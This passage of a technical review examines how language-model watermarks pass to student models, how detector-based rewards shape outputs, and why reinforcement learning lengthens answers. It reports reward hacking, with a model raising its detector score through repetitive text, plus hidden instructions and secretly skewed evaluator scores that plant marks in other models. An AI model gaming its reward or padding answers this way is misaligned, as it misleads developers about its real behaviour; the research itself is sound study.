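The green list covered a quarter of the vocabulary, so unwatermarked text would be about 25% green. The p-values in the first row correspond to roughly 54% green tokens for the teacher and 41% for the student. The student in the second row reached only about 29%.

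A student model can learn a watermark from a different kind of teacher model. Gu and colleagues trained Pythia 1.4B, a smaller model with a different vocabulary, on Llama's watermarked text. It learned the one-token green list about as well, with a median p-value of 4 × 10⁻⁶.

### Testing a model for traces

Gu and colleagues trained their students entirely on marked text. A developer who collects training data from many places might use only a little marked text, which leaves a mark too faint to find in an ordinary sample of the student's writing. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues designed a more sensitive test in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024). They call marked text "radioactive" if training on it leaves a detectable trace in the model.

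Llama-2-chat-7B generated 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens, using a watermark whose green list depended on the previous two tokens. Llama-1-7B was then fine-tuned on mixtures in which between 0% and 100% of the pairs were watermarked.

1. The tester feeds watermarked text through the student.
2. At each position, the tester records which token the student considers most likely to come next.
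3. The tester checks whether that prediction is on the green list for the preceding tokens.
4. The tester counts green predictions over hundreds of thousands of positions and compares the total with chance.

The test is sensitive because it puts the student in the contexts where the teacher's watermark was active. But a student can copy a watermarked phrase from earlier in the text it is reading, which would look like a learned preference, so the tester skips any context that has already appeared. In a version of the test that uses only the student's written answers, omitting this step gave p-values below 10⁻³⁰ for a model that had never trained on watermarked text.

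When 5% of the training data was marked, the p-value was below 10⁻⁵ even though the tester used none of the student's training examples. If the tester had kept the marked training text, 1% marked data was enough for a p-value below 10⁻³⁰. With access only to the student's answers and no record of its training data, the tester needed about 10% marked data for a p-value below 10⁻⁵.

The TextSeal study by Sander and colleagues extended this result to reasoning text in May 2026. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote solutions to 5,000 maths problems with each of three distortion-free watermarks (TextSeal, SynthID-Text and plain Gumbel-max) and once without a watermark. The researchers kept about 2,000 to 2,400 correct solutions from each set and fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter student on them. All three watermarks left clear traces in the student. For TextSeal, the p-value was 2 × 10⁻⁸⁴,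 or 4 × 10⁻¹¹⁰ when the test gave more weight to high-entropy tokens.

The watermarks didn't noticeably affect what the student models learned. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy rose from 64.5% before training to 75.5% for the student trained on unmarked solutions and to between 75.2% and 79.9% for those trained on watermarked ones. The students' ranking changed when the researchers gave them all the same number of solutions, and they found no significant difference from the unmarked control.

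A tiny p-value can come from a small change in the student's writing when the test covers many tokens. The TextSeal test scored between 1.4 and 2.2 million. In a green-list test of 2 million tokens with lists of equal size, a green rate of 50.7% would give a p-value of about 10⁻⁸⁴, though no reader would notice so weak a preference.

### What the student inherits

The student inherits a slight preference for some words over others, and the key determines which words. For example, the model might be equally likely to continue "The weather today was cold and" with "grey" or "overcast". If the key favours "grey" in this context, a student trained on enough of the marked text becomes more likely to write "grey". A different key could have taught it to prefer "overcast".

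This also explains why distortion-free watermarks leave traces. They preserve each token's probability on average over all keys, but a training set usually comes from one key or very few. With simple Gumbel-max sampling and a single key, a sampler that picks "grey" once will pick it again whenever the hashed tokens and the model's probabilities are the same, and the student can learn this like any other pattern. Gu and colleagues found that marking half the samples with one key and half with another made both marks much harder to learn. With the one-token green list, the median p-values rose from about 10⁻⁶ to between 0.01 and 0.03.

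The number of hashed tokens matters because the preference is different in every context. With Llama's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000 possible one-token contexts, about a billion two-token contexts and about 10¹⁸ four-token contexts. The common one-token contexts appear thousands of times in a student's training text, but most four-token contexts appear once or never. The student can't learn a separate preference for each, and the preferences of a distortion-free mark cancel out when averaged over many contexts. In the 2024 tests by Sander and colleagues, the typical p-value for a student trained on Gumbel-max text rose from about 10⁻⁴⁷ with one hashed token to about 10⁻³ with four.

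Google describes SynthID-Text as hashing four tokens, so a model trained on its output should pick up only a faint trace of the watermark. However, the TextSeal test could still detect a trace after training on SynthID-Text output with three hashed tokens.

### Whether length comes with the mark

A student learns when to stop from the same examples, so its answers should average about the same length. In the five-sentence example, a green-list watermark with δ = 2 and the stop token always red raised the average to 17.8 sentences. A student that copied those answers exactly would also average 17.8, even without a watermark of its own.

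The effect could compound if a provider trained its next model on its own marked text and kept using the same watermark. The two boosts would add, so the new model would write as if δ were 4. Its stopping probability would be 0.009, and its average answer would be about 112 sentences long. A new key for each model would prevent the stop token from being red every time.

A distortion-free watermark that hashes several tokens and switches off for repeated contexts should hardly affect the length of the student's answers, because it hardly affects the length of the examples. Imitation also doesn't reward the student for being detectable, as training on a detector's score would, so there is no reason to expect its answers to be longer than the examples.

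The share of marked text also matters. If 5% of the examples averaged ten sentences and the rest averaged five, the student would average only 5.25. A share of 5% is easily enough for the radioactivity test, so a developer could find clear evidence of marked training data in a model whose answers were barely longer than before.

Gu and colleagues came closest to testing this reasoning when they measured repetition, counting the share of three-token sequences in each text that had already appeared in it. The share was 3% for Llama without a watermark. Gumbel-max sampling with two hashed tokens raised it to 34%, and the student trained on that text also reached 34%, even though it used plain sampling.

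With four hashed tokens, the teacher's repetition was 9% and the student's was 11%, but the detector could barely find the watermark in the student's text. The student inherited this side effect more completely than the watermark itself, probably because the watermark consists of a huge number of separate preferences, while repetition is one general habit that a student can learn from many examples. A lower chance of stopping is also a general habit, so a student could inherit longer answers even if a detector finds no watermark in its text.

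Gu and colleagues also trained students on the teacher's full watermarked probabilities, computed on passages of ordinary web text. When the watermark hashed two tokens, this student's repetition was only 11%. They suggest it repeated itself less because it never trained on the teacher's repetitive passages. If so, a student is most likely to inherit longer answers when a developer trains it on complete watermarked answers, which is also the easiest way to train on another company's model.

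None of these papers reports, in its main text, the average length of answers from students trained on marked and unmarked text. Gu and colleagues couldn't have seen a difference in their main experiments, because every training sample was 256 tokens long and every test passage was 200. In a smaller experiment, they trained a chat model on marked answers of up to 1,024 tokens and let it stop by itself. When they asked it harmful questions, the responses judged harmful had a median length of 593 tokens, but they had no student trained on unmarked answers for comparison.

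Sander and colleagues (2024) trained a student model on watermarked text but reported only its benchmark scores. Their paper prints one set of example answers, to a request for three ways to help the environment. The student trained on unwatermarked data wrote a numbered list of 15 words, and the student trained only on watermarked data wrote a sentence of eight. These answers show no sign of padding, but one example can't establish a trend. The original Llama-1 answered the question and then continued into what looked like a grading scheme, while the fine-tuned models stopped after answering, so the training did affect when the models stopped.

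Filtering may also have hidden an effect. The 2024 study removed unfinished answers from the training data, which would have included any that reached the length limit. The TextSeal study discarded solutions that were unfinished or contained the same 100-character passage three or more times. After all the filters, 39.8% of the solutions with the plain Gumbel-max watermark remained, compared with 48.0% of the unmarked ones. Loops may account for some of this gap, since plain Gumbel-max is prone to them. Without such filters, the student model would also train on the unfinished and repetitive answers.

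### How long the marked text was

The TextSeal study reports how long a teacher model's answers were with and without the watermark. The teacher, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B, answered 6,000 questions in five languages under both conditions. The table gives average token counts.

| Language | Answer, unmarked → marked | Reasoning, unmarked → marked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 121 → 124 | 149 → 168 |
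| Arabic | 155 → 161 | 232 → 296 |
| Chinese | 146 → 144 | 203 → 224 |
| Hindi | 161 → 166 | 229 → 293 |
| Japanese | 181 → 181 | 280 → 294 |
| Overall | 147 → 150 | 207 → 240 |

The visible answers grew by about 2%, which could easily be chance. A student model that copied this difference would write three more tokens per answer.

The reasoning text grew by 16%. Sander and colleagues attribute this to sampling variance, but that explanation is doubtful because reasoning got longer in all five languages. If the lengths had a standard deviation as large as their average, chance would typically produce an overall difference of about 4 tokens, not 33. But a few dozen runaway responses could account for all of the extra text, and the averages can't rule that out.

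Even a distortion-free watermark could have a real effect. TextSeal preserves the probability of each token, but in most of these tests the researchers left it on when a context recurred, so a particular pair of keys could favour longer reasoning. A student trained on that reasoning might learn to reason for longer. This would make its responses slower and more expensive to produce, but it wouldn't pad the answers users see.

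### Marks made of visible text

Some marks consist of extra text. *Asking Back* (Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for companies that want to know whether someone has trained a model on their outputs without permission. The company gives its model a hidden instruction to answer the request in full and then ask what the user needs the answer for. A student model trained on these answers also asks such questions, even without the instruction, and the company can check for this by chatting with the student.

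The teacher was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and the students were three models of about a billion parameters each, from different developers. Each student trained on the teacher's answers to the same 3,009 prompts. The teacher had the instruction for every prompt in one version and for about a fifth of them in another. A third version, also with the instruction for about a fifth of the prompts, replaced the question with a sentence of advice, such as one beginning "Worth noting". Another language model checked the students' answers to 561 new prompts for the mark, and its labels agreed well with those of human annotators.

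| Training answers | Teacher | Gemma | OLMo | Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No mark (rate of follow-up questions) | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Question requested every time | 90.9% | 80.9% | 73.6% | 41.1% |
| Same, with paraphrased prompts | 60.4% | 47.9% | 54.9% | 17.7% |
| Question requested for a fifth of prompts | 17.9% | 15.5% | 32.0% | 16.0% |
| Same, with paraphrased prompts | 11.9% | 2.2% | 7.4% | 8.6% |
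| Advice requested for a fifth of prompts | 17.1% | 11.7% | 6.7% | 7.4% |

All three students learned to add the question. When only a fifth of the training answers had one, the prompts gave no sign of which answers those were. Gemma and Qwen then added one about as often as the teacher had on average, while OLMo did so almost twice as often. OLMo's result shows that a student can add text more often than its examples do, though Yang and colleagues have no confirmed explanation for it.

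A student that learns a green-list mark perfectly may still write exactly as many tokens as before, because the mark affects only which tokens it picks. If the mark is a follow-up question at the end of the answer, the student has to write the extra question, and the mark directly changes when it stops. The teacher would normally have stopped at the end of its answer, but when instructed to ask a follow-up question, it continued in about nine out of ten cases and stopped after the question. Gemma learned to do the same in about eight out of ten cases.

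PostMark watermarks a finished text by working chosen words into it. Its detector checks only for those words, but fitting them in made the texts much longer. A student model trained on PostMark's output would probably learn to write longer texts, whether or not it learned to use the chosen words.

Paraphrasing also affects the two kinds of mark differently. Rewording an answer replaces many of the tokens that carry a green-list mark, but a faithful paraphrase would presumably keep a follow-up question, which is part of the content. Yang and colleagues didn't test this, because they used a program to reword the users' prompts instead of the answers. The teacher then answered the new prompts, and the students trained on those answers. The teacher followed the hidden instruction less often in this test, which accounts for part of the students' drop. Yang and colleagues concede that a developer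 who knew about the mark could probably remove it by deleting closing questions.

Many of these follow-up questions are padding. Asked "what's 3 + 3?", the Gemma student trained on unmarked answers replied "6". The student trained on marked answers added "What will you be using this calculation for in your project?" The student trained on occasional advice gave the sum and then added a confused remark about when this approach to addition works best. It had learned to add advice even when it had nothing useful to say.

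Users may not object much. Twenty people chatted with the teacher under different versions of the instruction, and their average satisfaction stayed within 0.2 points of the unmarked version on a five-point scale. But the study was designed only to rule out a difference of a full point, and satisfaction with a conversation is a poor test of whether its closing questions were needed.

Yang and colleagues don't report average lengths either. If a question takes about 15 tokens, the Gemma student's questions would add about 12 tokens to its average answer. That is 10% of a 120-token answer, but many times the length of an answer like "6".

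The rest of the answer could also change length, possibly becoming shorter. In an early experiment with a 512-token limit, 525 of 1,000 responses from a student trained on unmarked answers didn't end with a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark, compared with 222 for a student trained to ask questions. Yang and colleagues conclude that the first student reached the limit more often. Learning to finish with a question may have taught the second student to end its answers sooner. But the count also includes complete answers that end without punctuation, such as a bare number or a block of code, and adding a closing question would remove these from the count without shortening them.

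## What does a model learn when detectability is the reward?

A model trained to score well on a detector learns to write text that is easier to detect, and it can also pick up visible habits such as stock phrases and repetition. The experiments so far don't show that this training lengthens answers, but they either limited text length or didn't report it. In theory, the effect on length depends on whether the score is a sum or an average over tokens, and on how the training penalises departures from the original model.

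### A detector in place of the reward model

Developers often train assistants with a reward model, a network that scores each response by how much people would probably like it. In *Learning to Watermark LLM-generated Text via Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Yao and Liu (2024) used a watermark detector as the reward model. Their training alternates between two steps.

1. They hold the detector fixed and train the language model towards higher detection scores.
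2. They hold the language model fixed and train the detector to score its text above human text.

In the first step, the main quantity that the training tries to raise for an answer y to a prompt x is

D(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)).

D is the detection score, and π and π₀ are the probabilities that the trained and original models assign to the whole answer. The log term, averaged over the trained model's answers, is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from the original. The weight β was 0.1.

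They trained OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B to continue news articles and to answer questions, many of them harmful. For the questions, they gave equal weight to detection and to an ordinary safety reward. The table gives the share of human texts that the detector wrongly flags when it is set to catch 99% of the model's texts.

| Model and task | Only the detector trained | Model and detector trained |
| --- | --- | --- |
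| OPT, news | 34.6% | 0.9% |
| OPT, questions | 8.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama 2, news | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 2, questions | 17.0% | 3.8% |

Perplexity on the news task fell slightly for both models. The safety score on the questions rose slightly for OPT and fell slightly for Llama.

The detector worked fairly well even before training changed the language model, because the model's text already differed from human text. The reward therefore partly encourages exaggerating whatever made the model's writing distinctive. If its answers were already longer than human ones, the detector could learn to use length as a clue, and training could make them longer still, or shorter still if they started out shorter. This couldn't happen in the news task, where every continuation had 128 tokens. Answers to the questions could vary in length, but Xu and colleagues don't report their lengths.

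They do print some pairs of answers with and without the watermark. The watermarked answer is longer in four of the seven pairs from OPT, shorter in two and the same length in one. The total falls from 105 words without the watermark to 90 with it, mostly because one answer shrinks from 62 words to 18. The five pairs from Llama total 236 words without the watermark and 234 with it. These pairs show no trend towards longer answers, but the sample is far too small to rule out an effect.

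The change in OPT's style is easier to see. Its watermarked answers repeat phrases such as "not suitable for discussion". When a user asks how mobsters make most of their income, the unmarked model refuses in 8 words. The watermarked model takes 28 words to refuse, padding its answer with a sentence about asking such questions in "the private or confidential realm".

Stock phrases carry almost no green-list watermark, but a trained detector can learn to recognise them. Rewarding a model for text that such a detector recognises could therefore encourage predictable filler, unlike rewarding it for green tokens.

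### Sums, z-scores and means

A trained detector is a large network, so its developers can't easily work out how much an extra sentence would raise the score. With a statistical test, they can calculate this from a formula. Let n be the number of tokens in a watermarked text, and let s be the fraction of tokens that are green minus the fraction expected by chance. If 60% are green and chance would give 50%, then s = 0.1. A developer could reward any of three quantities.

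- **The sum**, ns. Each extra token adds s, however long the text already is.
- **The z-score**, 2s√n. The next token adds about s/√n, so the gain shrinks as the text grows.
- **The mean**, s. More text of the same kind adds nothing.

| Length in tokens, with s = 0.1 | Sum | z-score | Mean | Rise in z from 100 more tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.83 |
| 200 | 20 | 2.8 | 0.1 | 0.64 |
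| 400 | 40 | 4.0 | 0.1 | 0.47 |
| 800 | 80 | 5.7 | 0.1 | 0.34 |

The choice of sum, z-score or mean also affects which text is worth adding. If an answer has a green rate of 60%, a short addition raises the sum if its own green rate is above 50%, the z-score if it is above about 55%, and the mean only if it is above 60%. Deleting a predictable sentence raises the mean. Training on the mean would therefore favour freely worded text and could shorten answers by removing stock phrases and passages copied from the question.

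### How a penalty limits the effect

Suppose a developer maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original model. Zhao, Wu and Block (2025), in *MarkTune*, apply a standard result to watermark rewards: the best possible model gives each answer y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β),

where R(y) is the reward. In the five-sentence example, the original model continues after each sentence with probability 0.8. If the reward is a sum that adds c for every sentence, the new probability of continuing is 0.8 × exp(c/β). The average length stays finite only while this is below 1, which requires c/β to be less than 0.223. Above that, each extra sentence earns more than the penalty takes away, and only a cap on length will stop the growth.

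The average number of sentences is always finite under a z-score reward, because the square root of length eventually grows more slowly than the penalty. The table gives this average for each reward. The z-score is scaled so that, in a five-sentence answer, a little extra text adds as much reward as it does under the sum.

| c/β | Sum | z-score | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
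| 0.1 | 8.6 | 7.2 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 43.7 | 10.7 | 5 |
| 0.3 | no limit | 15.8 | 5 |

These figures assume that the strength of the mark in each token is fixed, as it is when a decoding rule applies the watermark. A model in training can also learn to mark its text more strongly, and this changes the result for the z-score. If every token is a choice between two equally likely words, one green and one red, a 100-token answer with 70% green tokens has a z-score of 4, and so does a 400-token answer with 60%. The KL divergence is about z²/2 at any length, or roughly 8 for both answers, so the model gains nothing by writing more.

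This stops being true for very short answers. An answer needs at least 16 such choices to reach a z-score of 4. With exactly 16, every chosen token must be green, which raises the divergence to about 11. With fewer, the model can only reach 4 by writing more. A predictable answer has few real choices, so it can have fewer than 16 even at an ordinary length. A z-score reward with this penalty would therefore mainly lengthen short or predictable answers.

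If the reward is summed over tokens, the best watermark strength is the same at every length, so longer answers still receive more reward and length can still grow unchecked. If the reward is averaged over tokens, the divergence penalty still adds up with each token but the reward doesn't, which slightly favors shorter answers. Both results assume a penalty summed over the whole answer, as in the formula from Xu and colleagues. A penalty averaged over tokens would restrain length much less.

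### MarkTune

Zhao and colleagues start from GaussMark, an existing watermark that adds random noise to one of the model's weight matrices. The noise ξ is the secret key. To test a text, the detector computes the gradient g, which describes how small changes to those weights would affect the original model's log-probability of the text. It then measures how well g lines up with the noise:

ψ = ⟨ξ, g⟩ / (σ‖g‖),

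where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. For unmarked text, ψ has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, like a z-score.

MarkTune adds weaker noise than GaussMark and then trains the model by reinforcement learning, with ψ as the reward. The model writes eight continuations for each prompt, and training makes those with above-average scores more likely. To protect quality, the objective subtracts a multiple of the model's loss on human web text.

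The table gives results for Qwen3-4B-Base continuing news articles. The detection rates use a threshold that flags 1% of unmarked texts. Repetition is again the share of repeated three-token sequences.

| Training | Detected | Perplexity | Repetition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No watermark | 1.0% | 4.92 | 4% |
| GaussMark without training | 78.8% | 5.16 | 4% |
| MarkTune | 96.4% | 5.04 | 3% |
| MarkTune without the loss on human text | 99.2% | 5.88 | 6% |
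| MarkTune without the initial noise | 95.2% | 6.21 | 16% |
| MarkTune with a KL penalty towards the original model | 94.0% | 5.46 | 3% |
| MarkTune with a green-list z-score as the reward | 90.6% | 5.09 | 6% |

On Llama-2-7B, training raised detection from 71.2% to 98.2% with almost no change in perplexity. Zhao and colleagues left Xu and colleagues' method out of this comparison because it did not give useful detection under ordinary random sampling. The strong 2024 results may therefore depend heavily on the setup.

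The gradient g is a sum over tokens. If the tokens' contributions point in largely unrelated directions, the size of g grows with √n, and ψ should too. The measured detection rates were 41.4% at 50 tokens, 73.6% at 100 and 96.4% at 200. If scores vary as much as they do for unmarked text, these rates imply average scores of about 2.1, 3.0 and 4.1. Each doubling of length therefore multiplies the average score by about 1.4, which is consistent with √n growth.

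Longer text would therefore have earned a higher reward, but the experiment left almost no room for it. Rollouts stopped at 256 tokens, and the main tests used outputs of exactly 200. The results show that a model can learn to produce a stronger watermark in text of the same length, but not what it would have done without these length limits.

When training started without the noise, the model learned another way to raise its score, by producing repetitive text. Zhao and colleagues describe this as consistent with reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the developer wanted. Giving the loss on human text ten times as much weight brought repetition back to 4% but lowered detection to 81.2%. In a model free to choose its own length, repetition could also delay stopping, as it does in the loops that strong watermarks cause.

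The choice of quality term also affects length. A KL penalty can limit how much a model gains from longer answers, but it also weakens the watermark. When Zhao and colleagues used one and stopped training at about GaussMark's level of quality, they detected only 79.6% of texts, barely more than without training. The loss on human text gave much better results, but it doesn't directly penalise long answers, and it can discourage them only if the human texts include their endings. A developer who wants the strongest watermark therefore has a reason to choose the term that restrains length less.

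An, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking*, add terms to the reward to prevent hacking. They freeze the language model and train only a separate model that decides which tokens are green. Its reward rises when the watermark survives paraphrasing and falls when the watermark survives malicious edits, such as inserted hate speech. Without the extra terms, the trained model learned to recognise the edits themselves, even in text with no watermark. An and colleagues therefore penalise any score for unmarked text, edited or not, that differs from a neutral 0.5.

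A check like this wouldn't prevent padding, since a longer marked answer is easier to detect and unmarked text of the same length would still get a neutral score. The paper's method gives little reason to expect padding anyway, because the language model's weights never change and the detection score is a mean over tokens.

### A generator and detector trained as a pair

*Can You Finetune Your Binoculars?* (Elhassan, Orvieto and colleagues, 2025) also uses a score that averages over tokens. Binoculars, an existing detector, divides a measure of how surprising a text is by a measure of how well two related models' predictions of it match. Both measures are averages per token, so a longer text doesn't automatically get a higher or lower score.

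Elhassan and colleagues trained two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, for Llama 3.1 8B. One adapter generates text and the other helps detect it. The training pushes the scores of generated and human text apart, with a penalty if the generator's loss on human text rises above a set limit. The best settings raised AUROC from 0.950 to 0.968, while stronger settings lowered it to as little as 0.83.

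The method samples a text and then adjusts the adapters to change that text's score. Unlike reinforcement learning, it doesn't reward a high score by making the sampled text more probable, so even if long texts scored higher, training wouldn't directly make the generator more likely to write them.

Elhassan and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and don't report output lengths. Their watermarked model solved 75.7% of the GSM8K maths problems, compared with 68.2% for a model fine-tuned without the watermark. They credit the watermark with improving the model's reasoning. A model that wrote out more of its working could show the same gain, and token counts would help show whether this one did.

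### Marks learned from scores alone

A company can also leave a mark on someone else's model without supplying any text. In *Radioactive Feedback* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a student model writes every answer itself, and an outside evaluator returns only a score from 0 to 100. The evaluator secretly favours one of two alternatives, such as double or single quotation marks in code. If an answer would otherwise score at least 60, the evaluator adds 5 points for the favoured alternative and subtracts 5 for the other.

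Li and colleagues compared each marked student with one trained on ordinary scores. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the marked student used the favoured alternative. It counts only correct answers that clearly used one alternative or the other.

| Student | What the evaluator favoured | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | Double quotation marks in code | 17.7 to 33.3 |
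| Llama-3-8B | Closing a maths answer with "Therefore", not "So" | 43.6 to 64.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | Double quotation marks in code | 9.8 to 10.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | Closing a maths answer with "Therefore", not "So" | 6.0 to 11.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Certain programming strategies | 14.8 to 19.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Certain maths strategies | 8.9 to 11.6 |

The strategies in the last two rows affect more than wording. For example, one choice was whether to solve a geometry problem with or without coordinates. The marked students were about as accurate as the others, with differences between −0.3 and +2.1 percentage points. In two of the setups, Li and colleagues also tested whether the marks could identify a student. The test flagged all eight marked students and none of 40 unmarked models from other families.

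Even a tiny preference had an effect. On average, a shift of 1 point changed the 30-billion-parameter student's choices by 4.2 percentage points, a shift of 2.5 points changed them by 11.5 percentage points, and a shift of 5 points changed them by about 15.4 percentage points. Increasing the shift from 5 to 10 points added less than 2 percentage points.

How the training standardises scores helps to explain this. The student writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the training subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If all 16 answers are equally good and half use each alternative, a 5-point preference for one alternative gives standardised scores of +1 and −1, and so does a 1-point preference. The size of the preference matters only because answers also differ in quality.

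The same arithmetic would apply to length. If an evaluator consistently gave slightly higher scores to longer answers, a student could learn to write longer ones without training on watermarked text. Li and colleagues didn't test this. When choosing features, they looked for alternatives of similar quality and length, which makes an effect on length less likely. They capped answers at 2,048 tokens but don't report the answers' actual lengths.

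A provider could equally favour a feature that adds text, such as a closing summary or the follow-up question that Yang and colleagues used as a mark. The student would then learn to pad its answers because the padding identifies the provider. This habit might be hard to remove without training specifically against it. After 1,024 steps of ordinary fine-tuning, the 30-billion-parameter student had kept almost all of its preference for the favoured strategies. Training that rewarded the opposite choices cut the effect from 15.4 percentage points to 1.8, but only after 2,048 steps.

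## How does reinforcement learning lengthen answers without any watermark?

Reinforcement learning can double the length of a model's answers without any watermark. The best-documented cause is a reward that favours long answers, which lengthens the text that users see. Some training algorithms also divide the loss by the length of each response, which can make responses longer or shorter. Researchers have measured this effect mainly in maths training, where most of the text is reasoning. Because ordinary training can change length this much, a longer answer from a watermarked model is no evidence that the watermark caused the extra length.

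### Rewards that favour long answers

Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked one as better. The usual method takes the probability that answer A beats answer B to be

exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))),

and adjusts the rewards R until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. Anything that helps predict those choices can affect the reward, including length.

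Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, studied this with three sets of choices between answers. Always picking the longer answer would have matched 55.7% of the choices for general questions, 59.6% for technical questions and 63.1% for dialogue. These imbalances are fairly small, but the reward models learned from them to tie reward strongly to length. Across eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward averaged 0.72 for general questions, 0.55 for technical questions and 0.67 for dialogue.

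The reward models seem to have learned little from most of the pairs. They became confident about a few easy pairs, in which the longer answer was usually the preferred one. When a reward model was confidently wrong about a pair, it had usually scored the longer answer higher.

The researchers then trained Llama-7B models against these rewards with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. For comparison, they trained other models on a reward that depended only on length:

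R = 1 − |n/L − 1|,

where n is the number of tokens and L is a target length between 120 and 250. Win rates in the table are against the model before reinforcement learning, with other language models as judges.

| Measure | General questions | Technical questions | Dialogue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Tokens after training on the reward model | 230 | 257 | 94 |
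| Tokens after training on length alone | 118 | 252 | 98 |
| Win rate, reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one, but the judges weren't simply choosing the longer text. The longest of eight answers from the original model averaged 141 tokens on general questions and won only 48% of comparisons, while the model trained on length alone won 56% with 118 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the model had to reach its target length with more descriptive text. Without the penalty, answers grew to 167 tokens and won 53%.

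So some of the extra text was useful, at least to these judges, but much of it probably wasn't. In one variation, the researchers standardised the rewards during training, and the average answer to a general question had 128 tokens instead of 230. The judges preferred the shorter answers 49% of the time, so they apparently got almost nothing from the roughly 100 extra tokens.

### Length growth in newer chat models

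Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained two Qwen3 models on prompts from real users and scored the responses with a recent reward model. They used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares several responses to the same prompt. They switched off the models' reasoning mode, so the growth in length was in the visible answer. Arena-Hard-Auto and AlpacaEval are sets of user requests, and another language model judges the answers to them.

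| Model and training | Arena-Hard-Auto score | Tokens | AlpacaEval score | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, before | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B, standard GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B, rescaled reward | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B, standard GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B, rescaled reward | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

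Standard GRPO doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's answers on Arena-Hard-Auto. When trained with a rescaled reward, the same model scored slightly higher with answers of almost the original length. The extra tokens, about 1,165 per answer, therefore brought no measurable benefit. This is strong evidence of padding, although a model judged the answers and its scores may differ from a human reader's.

The rescaled reward is

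R × 1 / (1 + αn/m),

where n is the length of the response, m is the average length of the responses to that prompt, and α is 0.33. A response of average length keeps 75% of its reward, and one twice as long keeps 60%. The longer response therefore has to earn a reward about 25% higher to come out level.

A simpler correction subtracts a penalty for each token. Li and colleagues found that this lowered the quality reward at every strength they tried, because a model can always gain by writing less, even if the answer is bad. Multiplication avoids this problem because shortening an answer that earns no reward doesn't help.

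### Length bias in current reward models

Developers have known about length bias for years, and some now curate their training data to remove it. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested whether this works. For each of many school maths problems, they collected a wrong solution, a correct one of similar length, and a wordier version of the correct one. The wordy solutions averaged 477 words and the concise ones 171. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct solution to the wrong one equally often, whether the correct one is concise or wordy.

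| Reward model | Prefers concise correct solution | Prefers wordy correct solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The older model was no better than chance at choosing between solutions of similar length, but strongly favoured long ones. The four newer models penalised wordiness enough that they more often preferred a wrong solution to a wordy correct one.

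This is hard to reconcile with the Qwen3 results, because Skywork-Llama-8B is the reward model that Li and colleagues used when the answers doubled in length. Its bias may depend on the type of text. On RewardBench2, a more varied benchmark, Fein and colleagues found that its rewards still had a correlation of 0.267 with length. Inflating a maths solution adds nothing useful, whereas longer answers to open requests often contain more information, examples or formatting, any of which the reward model might favour.

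Even a weak preference for length may also be enough to lengthen answers, because it could add up over hundreds of training steps. In the experiment with secretly adjusted scores, a shift of 1 point in 100 changed a student model's habits. Testing a reward model on fixed examples is therefore a poor way to predict how long the trained model's answers will be.

### Dividing the loss by length

Even a reward that ignores length completely can change it, depending on how the algorithm spreads the reward over tokens. In GRPO, the model writes G responses to each prompt. If response i has reward Rᵢ, its advantage is

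Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Apart from limits on the size of each update and an optional KL penalty, training raises

(1/G) Σᵢ (1/nᵢ) Σₜ rᵢₜ Aᵢ.

Here nᵢ is the number of tokens in response i, and rᵢₜ is the current probability of its token t divided by the probability when the model sampled it. Training makes a response's tokens more probable if its advantage Aᵢ is positive and less probable if it is negative. Because of the factor 1/nᵢ, each token gets a weight of Aᵢ/nᵢ.

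Suppose a model writes two right answers to a maths problem, each with a reward of 1, and two wrong ones, each with a reward of 0. The right answers have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If one wrong answer has 100 tokens and the other 400, the penalty per token is 0.01 for the short one and 0.0025 for the long one.

This affects the decision to stop. Suppose both wrong answers could have ended after 100 tokens. The short one did, and its stop token gets a penalty of 0.01. The long one continued, and the token it chose instead gets a penalty of 0.0025. Both choices led to a wrong answer, but training discourages stopping four times as strongly as continuing.

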